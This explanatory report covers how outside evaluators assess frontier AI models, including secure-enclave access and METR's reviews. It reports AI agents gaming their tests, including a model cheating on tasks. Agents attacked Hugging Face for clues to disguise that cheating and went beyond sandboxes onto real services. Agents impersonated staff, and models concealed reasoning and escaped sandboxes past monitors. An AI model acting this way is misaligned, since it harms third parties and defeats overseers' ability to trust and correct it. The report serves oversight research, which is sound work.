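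Financial figures are less direct. In June 2026 Epoch found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing faster than the cash from their operations, and was on course to exceed it by the end of the year. This shows how much the companies are betting on AI, though they could be wrong. The price of a released model gives a rough upper limit on what it costs to run, provided the company isn't selling at a loss, but internal models have no price to use for such an estimate.

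Even a perfect estimate of computation wouldn't show what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations. Such an estimate is more useful for checking a claim that a company has slowed down. A company could hardly build and power a huge new site unnoticed, but it could train a better model on the chips it already has.

### Employees who speak out

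Employees can describe internal models, ignored warnings and safety work that never happened. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several researchers said the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. But OpenAI had permitted these conversations. An employee who says the same thing without permission risks being fired or sued for breach of confidence.

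Former employees face similar pressure. Vox reported in May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report. California's SB 53 now protects staff responsible for assessing critical risks when they tell the authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger, but it doesn't entitle them to give documents to an outside evaluator.

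Whistleblowers are also an unpredictable source, and each sees only part of a company. An outsider often can't check an account without exposing the person who gave it. August mentions that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called this summer for the US government to build a mechanism for a possible pause in development. Many employees are therefore willing to express concern publicly, but such a petition contains little evidence that an evaluator could use.

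### Three investigations of the Hugging Face attack

At least three groups outside OpenAI investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, and each used different records. Their findings show how much outsiders could have learned if OpenAI had refused to cooperate.

Hugging Face published the first account on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. Its staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials. They could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. They thought it could be a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model.

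Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI's agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

METR investigated next, and OpenAI supplied both of its main sources. One was a copy of the message board where the agents coordinated, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chains of thought. METR could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind most of the attack, so METR couldn't query it, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either.

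To check whether its data was complete, METR drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This was a good test for missing transcripts, but it couldn't detect anything missing from both the transcripts and the board data.

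The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

A third investigation used only public traces. On 11 September, three people at a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched for related activity and found that agents had stored fragments of code in almost a million web links. With researchers from several other organisations, they reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and published them on 25 September in *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (Swarm traces). Hugging Face confirmed that the scripts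 matched its own evidence, but it hadn't known about this set of links, which had been public for more than two months. The researchers told OpenAI one day before publication.

| Question | Hugging Face's logs and the open web | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do to Hugging Face? | Answered in detail | The same events from the agents' side |
| Which models were involved? | Unknown to Hugging Face before OpenAI came forward | About 95% an internal research model, about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
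| How many agents took part? | A swarm of unknown size | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 of them in the attack |
| Why did they do it? | Partly: they searched Hugging Face's internal messages for details of their own test | They wanted to learn how the test was scored, and knew the attack was out of scope |
| What had happened earlier? | Agents were editing a German wiki by May | OpenAI gave a public talk about earlier incidents, but excluded them from METR's investigation |

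Without information from OpenAI, the public would still have known about the attack and how it worked. Outsiders might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, because one set of scripts referred to a software repository inside the company. But they found those scripts two months later, when they already knew whose agents to look for.

It would have been much harder to learn why the agents did it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had assumed they were trying to steal the answers to their test. The transcripts showed that the agents had already found a way to generate the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to make their cheating look legitimate to the automated scorer. This is probably the most important finding in METR's report for anyone trying to predict what such agents will do next, and it came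 from OpenAI's data.

The open web was more useful for events that OpenAI had left out. In late August, researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agents found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers, Reuters reported. OpenAI replied that this activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. That may be true, but Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months without disclosing it. Volunteers began finding other sites within hours of the Reuters story, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) soon reported 12 more.

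Fortune described the agents on those sites only as "seemingly built by OpenAI". Such caution is sensible, because anyone who finds an agent's traces may work out which model left them and still blame the wrong organisation. The AI agents that probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff in October 2026 came from a third-party alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An agent that the UK institute was testing had also invented human identities and tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

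### Account bans and safe harbours

Researchers who rely on public access have to accept the company's terms of service. These commonly forbid customers to bypass safety measures, which researchers have to do to test them. A company that objects can close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that this risk discourages useful research, and they asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, perhaps with universities or other independent bodies vetting the researchers. OpenAI and Cohere already offered some legal protection at the time, although its scope was unclear.

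The EU's Code of Practice has since extended a limited version of the idea to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta, through its ban on retaliation.

Companies reasonably worry about going further, since a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. Vetting would help, but even if a company promises not to punish researchers, its filters can still block their work. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff, who had done nothing wrong. METR's investigators ran into OpenAI's cybersecurity filters while working at its offices, and needed OpenAI to lift them. So a full test of a hosted model may need the company's help even when the law protects the tester.

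A safe harbour also protects researchers only from the developer that grants it. The public links from the July attack contained Hugging Face's access keys and details of its internal systems. The researchers reported the keys, which Hugging Face had already revoked, and removed sensitive details from the published data, some of them at Hugging Face's request. If a key had still worked, using it to explore Hugging Face's systems would have been another intrusion, even with a safe harbour from OpenAI.

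### How far can indirect evidence bound an internal model?

The main objection to these methods is that none directly tests a company's unreleased models. The July attack came closest, because an internal model acted on the public internet and left a record that outsiders could study. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as a prototype not intended for release. But the record exists only because OpenAI lost control of its agents. Researchers can't repeat the attack under controlled conditions, and the record shows some of what the model could do but not the limits of its abilities.

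Indirect evidence works well for setting a minimum on how capable a company's internal AI is. A company can use any model it sells or can download, so the AI available to its staff is at least as capable as the best of those. Evaluators can then make a best guess about the internal model by extending the public trend to allow for the delay between internal use and release, but a single breakthrough could put the real model well above that guess.

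Setting a maximum on what internal models can do is much harder. One method is to reason that if they could do something dramatic, somebody outside would probably have noticed. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used what it calls "noteworthy absences of evidence" alongside the companies' own information.

How much silence is worth depends on the chance that outsiders would have noticed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an internal model has some dangerous ability. If it did, there would be an 80% chance of visible signs by now. When no signs appear, the probability falls to

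(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the chance of visible signs were only 20%, the same silence would lower the probability only to about 44%.

If an AI greatly sped up a company's research, outsiders would probably soon see the effect in the company's products. But they might find no evidence of a model that quietly sabotaged experiments or evaded its monitors. Agents were editing the German wiki by May, but researchers didn't report the activity until September, even though the wiki was public. The university chatbot in August left no public trace, so only someone with the access logs could have known what it had done.

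METR's *Frontier Risk Report* set an upper limit on what internal agents could do, concluding that they couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. METR based that conclusion partly on benchmarks and public reports that other researchers could check, but it also depended on details of the models' architecture that only the companies could supply.

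## The companies' case for limiting access, and secure forms of access

Companies seldom share details of their models' architecture with outsiders, partly because they fear criticism. An outsider with deep access could also leak the model, the methods used to produce it, or dangerous text it has generated. Helping outsiders also takes staff time during the busy weeks before a release. Security researchers have proposed several ways to give evaluators access while limiting these risks, and companies have tried some of them.

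### What the companies could lose

A model's weights are probably the most damaging thing for a company to lose. Anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take them back. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, a model still in development, to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, attributes the leak to human and technical errors and weak protections. The leak supports companies' fears about outside access, because it followed a decision to trust outsiders. But Meta had given the researchers copies of the weights, which most evaluations don't require.

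Training methods are harder to protect than the model itself because they are short enough to memorise. An evaluator could easily remember that a company got better results by changing the order of its training data, and might work at a rival's offices the following month. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. That case involved an insider, though, and Hurel and colleagues cite no case of an evaluator passing one developer's methods to another.

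Evaluators also handle hazardous material. Their records of tests on helpful-only models may contain instructions that the public versions would refuse to write. Documents about safeguards are also sensitive because they could help an attacker bypass those safeguards, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

Supporting outside evaluators also takes time. To repeat a developer's test, outsiders may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Forum warns that thorough replication takes substantial time and computing power, and that few organisations can do it both rigorously and securely. The employees who know enough to help are probably also busy preparing the release.

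The risk of a leak grows with every evaluator a company admits. Suppose each of five evaluators has an independent 1% chance of a serious leak every year. The chance of at least one such leak in five years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. A company could therefore reasonably accept one evaluator but refuse a fifth.

The Forum therefore wants developers to share only the minimum information necessary, and evaluators to show that they can protect it before they receive it. Both conditions are ordinary security practice. The Forum accepts that outsiders bring independence and expertise, but regards their work as a complement to internal testing. Sharing only the minimum works well when an evaluator has a fixed task, such as repeating a benchmark, but badly when an evaluator is looking for a problem that nobody has described yet and can't say in advance which records are necessary.

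Some in the industry wanted much less outside testing. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the EU should only encourage outside assessment before release, and only under three conditions: the model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacks the expertise to assess them, and it can find qualified assessors. It also opposed the draft's emphasis on grey-box and white-box access. A large developer could nearly always say it had enough expertise, so the second condition would have exempted most large developers. Nor can a company provide an independent assessment of its own model, however skilled its staff. The final Code kept outside testing as a commitment, with exceptions.

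### Evaluators as a weak point

METR's two security incidents in 2026 are some evidence for the companies' worry. After investigating with outside consultants, METR concluded that the attackers had taken no sensitive information in either case, but it still described both as near misses.

The March theft went on for three weeks partly because METR's staff were accustomed to heavy usage and strange errors when they tested models. The developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived to alert anyone, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. But METR kept sensitive work separate from ordinary research, so the researcher whose key the attackers stole had no access to unreleased models or confidential company data, and the damage was limited to credits.

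The May incident cost less but is more worrying, because that separation had failed. METR had accidentally put some sensitive model output in a database meant for less sensitive material, and a fault in a public tool made that output reachable in principle. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes the attackers neither discovered the fault nor reached the data. It has since hired a security lead, added alerts for unusual spending and moved its public tools to a separate environment.

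Outside tests can also harm people unconnected to the evaluator or the developer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed two such cases on 4 August. In the first, the UK institute was testing agents' hacking abilities on simulated networks, with some safeguards off and internet access on to make conditions realistic. Some agents went beyond the simulation and used real outside services. The institute identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. In the second, Irregular, a security testing company, had intended to keep its tests offline, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. One model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target.

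OpenAI responded in August by saying it would review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks." The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies high-risk tests and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It was also to cover isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly partners report incidents. The statement itself set no new rules.

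These cases justify stricter conditions for dangerous tests, but they don't show that evaluators are more careless than developers. The UK institute began its evaluation on 25 July, noticed unusual activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The same month, OpenAI took at least a week to discover that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

### Working on the company's hardware

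The simplest protection is to bring the evaluator to the data. The company provides a desk, a computer and an account. The evaluator reads records and runs tests on the company's systems. The company can log what they open, and nothing leaves without a review. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack this way at OpenAI's premises, and METR's team at Anthropic also uses company hardware.

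On-site access greatly reduces the risk that an evaluator's own network will leak weights or transcripts. It also lets evaluators do things that no remote system allows, such as asking an engineer why a log has a gap. But evaluators will still remember some of what they learned after they leave, which is presumably one reason Anthropic normally withholds architecture even from a team it treats much like employees.

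On-site work protects the company better than it protects the evaluator. When evaluators work on the company's computers, the company may be able to see which questions they ask and which records they open, and could work out what they suspect. Evaluators who want to reuse a secret test have to trust the company not to train on it.

### Matching the controls to the test

Not every test needs the same precautions. Hurel and colleagues propose a method for choosing them, which they developed with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and security research. Google funded the project. A developer first identifies what kind of access a test requires, then looks up the main risks of that access in a matrix, and finally chooses controls for those risks. Part of the matrix looks like this:

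| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from knowledge of the methods | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or activations | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |

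Suppose an evaluator needs to read a model's activations for a month. The matrix rates theft and accidental exposure high, so the developer could keep the weights in protected hardware or in an environment that allows no exports. The two sides would screen the evaluator's staff and review logs of each session. The contract would require the evaluator to report breaches and destroy leftover data, and the login would expire at the end of the month. For tests of the most dangerous abilities, the developer could also limit access according to each evaluator's clearance or the scope of the test.

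This is more sensible than treating all deep access as equally dangerous, though the ratings are expert judgments and some of the threats are hypothetical. Some of the risks would also exist without outside evaluators. The matrix gives query access a high rating for bypassing safeguards, but any customer can try that once a company sells access to the model. Customers can also try to copy a model by training another one on its answers, as OpenAI suspected the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing.

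The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues uses the access levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but defines them slightly differently. Charnock and colleagues include the raw chain of thought in AL1, while the RUSI report puts it in AL2. A developer and an evaluator who agree on "AL1 access" could therefore disagree about whether it covers the model's reasoning, so any contract should list the specific signals the evaluator can access.

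### How protected hardware works

Logs and contracts mostly help after something has gone wrong, but confidential computing can stop an evaluator from taking the weights. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data it holds in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

Both sides need to know which software the enclave is running before they trust it with their secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these fingerprints along with a fresh random number from the user, so nobody can pass off an old report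 as a new one. The user compares the fingerprints with the expected ones and sends data only if they match.

A fingerprint is useful only if the user knows which software it identifies. Ideally, the source code is public, so anyone can rebuild the program and check that the fingerprint matches. But a developer may want to hide parts of the code that runs its model, and that hidden code could copy the evaluator's test questions. Trask and colleagues propose letting hidden code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

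The same fingerprints can show which model answered. If the enclave also computes a hash of the weights, the developer can't quietly substitute a safer or more capable version between tests. The hash alone doesn't show that customers get the same model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype that publishes signed test results in a public registry. Users could check these against the system they are using, but only if the developer also ran its commercial service in enclaves. A white paper from Anthropic sets out design principles for such a service.

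### One query through the glass-box design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes adding two controls to enclaves. A standard interface would let evaluators analyse a model's internal signals without seeing its weights, and a controlled exit would limit what leaves the enclave. The paper calls this a "glass-box" design because evaluators can look inside the model but can't take it away.

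Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model is deliberately failing 500 questions about computer security. She can't tell from its answers alone. She writes a program that gives the model a separate set of questions, sometimes with an instruction to fail on purpose. The program records the activations in one layer and trains a simple classifier on them to distinguish deliberate failures from honest attempts. It then applies the classifier to the 500 suspicious failures.

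The evaluator and the company each check the enclave's fingerprints and approve the code. The company sends the enclave its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends it her encrypted questions. Neither can read what the other has sent.

Her program then requests the activations from the interface. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has proposed a similar architecture. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes it for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service the paper used. The architecture's interface lets an evaluator record activations, change them to see how the model's behaviour shifts, see which specialised parts of the model handled an input, and measure how strongly each part of an input affected the output. She can't request the weights themselves.

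The classifier runs inside the enclave, and the exit checks the result before releasing it. Suppose the released result shows that the classifier was right 94% of the time on examples it had not seen, and that it labelled 310 of the 500 failures as deliberate. The evaluator now has evidence that the model was holding back, provided that unprompted failures look like the ones she asked for. The company has kept its weights and the activations. The length of a single raw activation record would have revealed how wide that layer was, but these two figures reveal almost nothing about the design. If the company has agreed to let the evaluator hide her questions, it doesn't learn them.

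Limiting how much data can leave the enclave protects weights well because they are so large. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that Pour Demain used in a trial, has about 744 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. If only 10 megabytes could leave each day, a thief would need about 400 years to get them all out. But a description of a valuable training method might fit in a few kilobytes, so a size limit would not stop it from leaving. The company would have to inspect the content of each result.

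### What exists so far

Nobody has yet reported using the whole design on a closed frontier model. The ICML paper's authors consider the protected hardware ready for production, but the interface for evaluations still needs to be built and tested. Several trials have covered parts of the problem:

| Trial | Model | What the evaluator could do | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's own models | Ask biology questions that Anthropic couldn't see | Secret weights |
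| Pour Demain, by June 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Record internal activations | Secret weights |
| Google and outside partners, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Ask secret questions and grade the answers | Access to internals; full inspection of the code |

The 2024 trial used only five rows of biology data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and data were in the enclave, and that each side could approve or refuse every computation. OpenMined, which supplied the software, reports in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's. The trial therefore tested the procedure but not whether a company would be willing to rely on it.

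Pour Demain's trial showed that evaluators can read the internals of a very large model inside an enclave. Encryption slowed this work by 33% to 38%, but slowed ordinary use of a model by only 5% to 7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma trace most of the difference to the analysis software. A graphics processor normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions, but software that copies out activations at each layer has to disable this shortcut. The processor then exchanges many more encrypted messages with the rest of the computer. Better software could remove some of the delay, and evaluators could probably tolerate the rest.

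Google's pilot was the first to put a company's proprietary model and another organisation's secret test in the same enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, supplied questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The questions came from a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content in its own national context.

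The pilot kept evaluators' tests more secret but did not give them deeper access to the model. Secrecy is still useful, because a model that has seen a test during training can score well without having the ability being tested. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A government could also test a model on classified questions without showing them to the developer.

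In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper supports a weaker claim. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and the engineers couldn't restrict all of it to approved functions. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce every part of the enclave's software from its source. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the enclave's signature. Trask and colleagues explain that breaking an enclave's protection would normally require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company being tested. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which was still much safer than sending its questions to Google in plain text.

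The model was also small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues list running on many processors together, which the largest models need, as future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap across the field between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

### Which worries the hardware removes

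Enclaves address the worry about stolen weights best, because the evaluator never holds the weights and so thieves can't steal them from her, even if her office has poor security. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but considers it a significant extra layer of defence. A company already accepts some risk when it lets employees work with its weights, so it can't reasonably demand that an enclave be flawless.

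Secure enclaves do less to protect trade secrets. An enclave can stop raw activations from leaving, but many of the facts evaluators now want, such as what employees know about an incident, are not in the model. To gather those facts, for example through interviews, evaluators would still need on-site access and confidentiality agreements.

An enclave would only partly solve the problem of hazardous outputs. An automated grader inside it could release a score and destroy the text, but human experts would still have to read answers that a computer can't judge. An enclave with no outside connection would also have prevented what happened at Irregular. But it wouldn't suit the UK institute's test, which gave agents internet access to make the conditions realistic. For tests like that, evaluators need close monitoring and clear instructions about what the agents may touch. The institute identified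 the lack of such instructions as a possible cause of its incident.

So far the hardware hasn't saved much staff time either. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was people negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. With standard contracts and reusable software, a company could approve a set of tests once and evaluators could repeat them on each new model. That would make outside testing easier to fit into a release schedule. Until then, a company two weeks from a launch can truthfully say it has no time to set up an enclave.

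A company may also refuse a test because it fears the result. In the double-blind procedure, both sides must approve the code before it runs, which protects the company's secrets but also lets it reject a test that might embarrass it. The controlled exit gives it a similar opportunity to block results. A rival could not use the figure of 310 deliberate failures in the example to build a better model, but the figure could delay a launch. Other results, such as a precise measure of an unreleased model's abilities, might be important for public safety and also let competitors learn how far ahead the company is. Software can enforce a rule about which results leave the enclave, but people have to agree on the rule, and they should do so before the test runs, when neither side knows whom the result will embarrass.

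## Does deeper access change what evaluators find?

Embedded teams and secure enclaves take money and staff time and reduce a company's secrecy, so it matters whether evaluators with more access reach different conclusions. Apollo Research argues that outside tests of the newest models will mislead unless evaluators can see inside the model. Sceptics answer that access achieves little while the methods for using it are weak. METR's work contains good evidence for both views.

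### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, bases its argument on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave better in a test than it will after release. Evaluators can find this awareness by reading the raw chain of thought if the model writes it down there, but otherwise they have to examine the model's activations, the internal signals it produces while working out an answer.

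Neither method shows whether awareness changes what the model does. To test that, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. Removing passages about whether it was being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. By the first comparison, an evaluator who didn't edit the reasoning would have missed nearly half of the covert actions. An ordinary customer can't run this experiment because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning.

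Anthropic has looked in its own models for awareness of being tested that they don't put in writing. It used probes (simple classifiers that detect a particular feature in a model's activations) and a tool that turns activations into text. In Claude Mythos Preview, these methods found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. A later technique found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's and Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals associated with being tested, some forms of misaligned behaviour became more common.

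Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to, at a minimum, a model's raw chain of thought, its activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested, Apollo says outsiders should get the same control. It also says evaluators should get whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This is the most practical of Apollo's demands, because a company can hardly call a kind of access technically impossible when its own staff already have it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, likewise argues that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre lack the time and access to test rigorously for such suspicion.

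But Anthropic's own staff produced the white-box results. These results show more signs of awareness in the model's activations than in its written reasoning, though they don't establish that an outside team with the same access would have judged the model's overall risk differently. A figure like 16% is also hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what a model suspected.

### Less reasoning to read

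Raw chain of thought was the main form of deeper model access that evaluators gained in 2026, and it is becoming less informative. UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

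The institute measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. A model that can solve maths problems without writing anything may also need to write less when planning to deceive someone, though the two tasks are different.

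The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with 32% for a model code-named Derwent, whose developer the institute didn't disclose, and less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught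 nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Evaluators who can only read the reasoning could try to measure the effect of this suspicion by comparing runs where the model was suspicious with runs where it wasn't, but the comparison would be statistically weak because only four runs in a hundred would be in the second group. They would have to remove the suspicion artificially, by editing the reasoning or suppressing the internal signal, which is what Apollo is asking for. UK AISI doesn't think any other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning, so evaluators would still need the reasoning even if they had access to activations.

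### What METR learned from Anthropic's documents

Information access has a longer record than white-box access. METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about risk between October 2025 and May 2026, each time with access to non-public material.

The first review covered Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Anthropic at first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

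That correction mattered because Anthropic's case relied on the model being unable to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason at length about a bad goal. It could act on the goal "instinctively" and never write it down, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such goals down.

METR still took much of this on trust. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. During the process, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic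 fixed problems METR had pointed out.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested there could be more. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

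The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how people used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey showed little about overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. In addition, Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

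A small sample is a serious weakness when the conclusion is that something can't happen. If 20 randomly chosen employees all answer no to a question, as many as 14% or so of all staff could still answer yes, at the usual 95% level of confidence, since 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. If one of the 20 never answered but the summary counts them as a no, 5% of the reported answers are also false.

METR objected to the reasoning as well. Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, but a model could speed up AI research substantially, and dangerously, before it could do all of the work. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations had since indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields.

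In all three reviews, access to non-public information led METR to criticise the argument but not to reject the conclusion. In March and May, evidence from after the release supported the conclusion where Anthropic's argument was weak. This does not show that the access was unnecessary, because these models were too limited for some of the dangers in question, and a company could therefore reach the right conclusion with a poor argument. With a more capable model, a poor argument would be more likely to lead to a wrong conclusion, and if the model were still inside the company, there would be no evidence from weeks of public use to provide reassurance.

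### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR had unusually good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the model's raw chain of thought, a version without safeguards, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding tool, and updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire. METR still couldn't produce a time horizon it considered robust, because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

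METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
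| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

An example shows why the numbers are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times. It solves the task honestly once, cheats three times and fails twice. Its success rate is 1 in 6 if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 3 if the cheating runs are excluded, and 4 in 6 if cheating counts as success. With METR's logistic formula and a slope of 0.7, this task alone would imply a 50% horizon of about 3, 8 or 32 hours. In practice METR fits the curve to the whole suite, but cheating on the longest tasks has a large effect because those tasks determine where the top of the curve falls.

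None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

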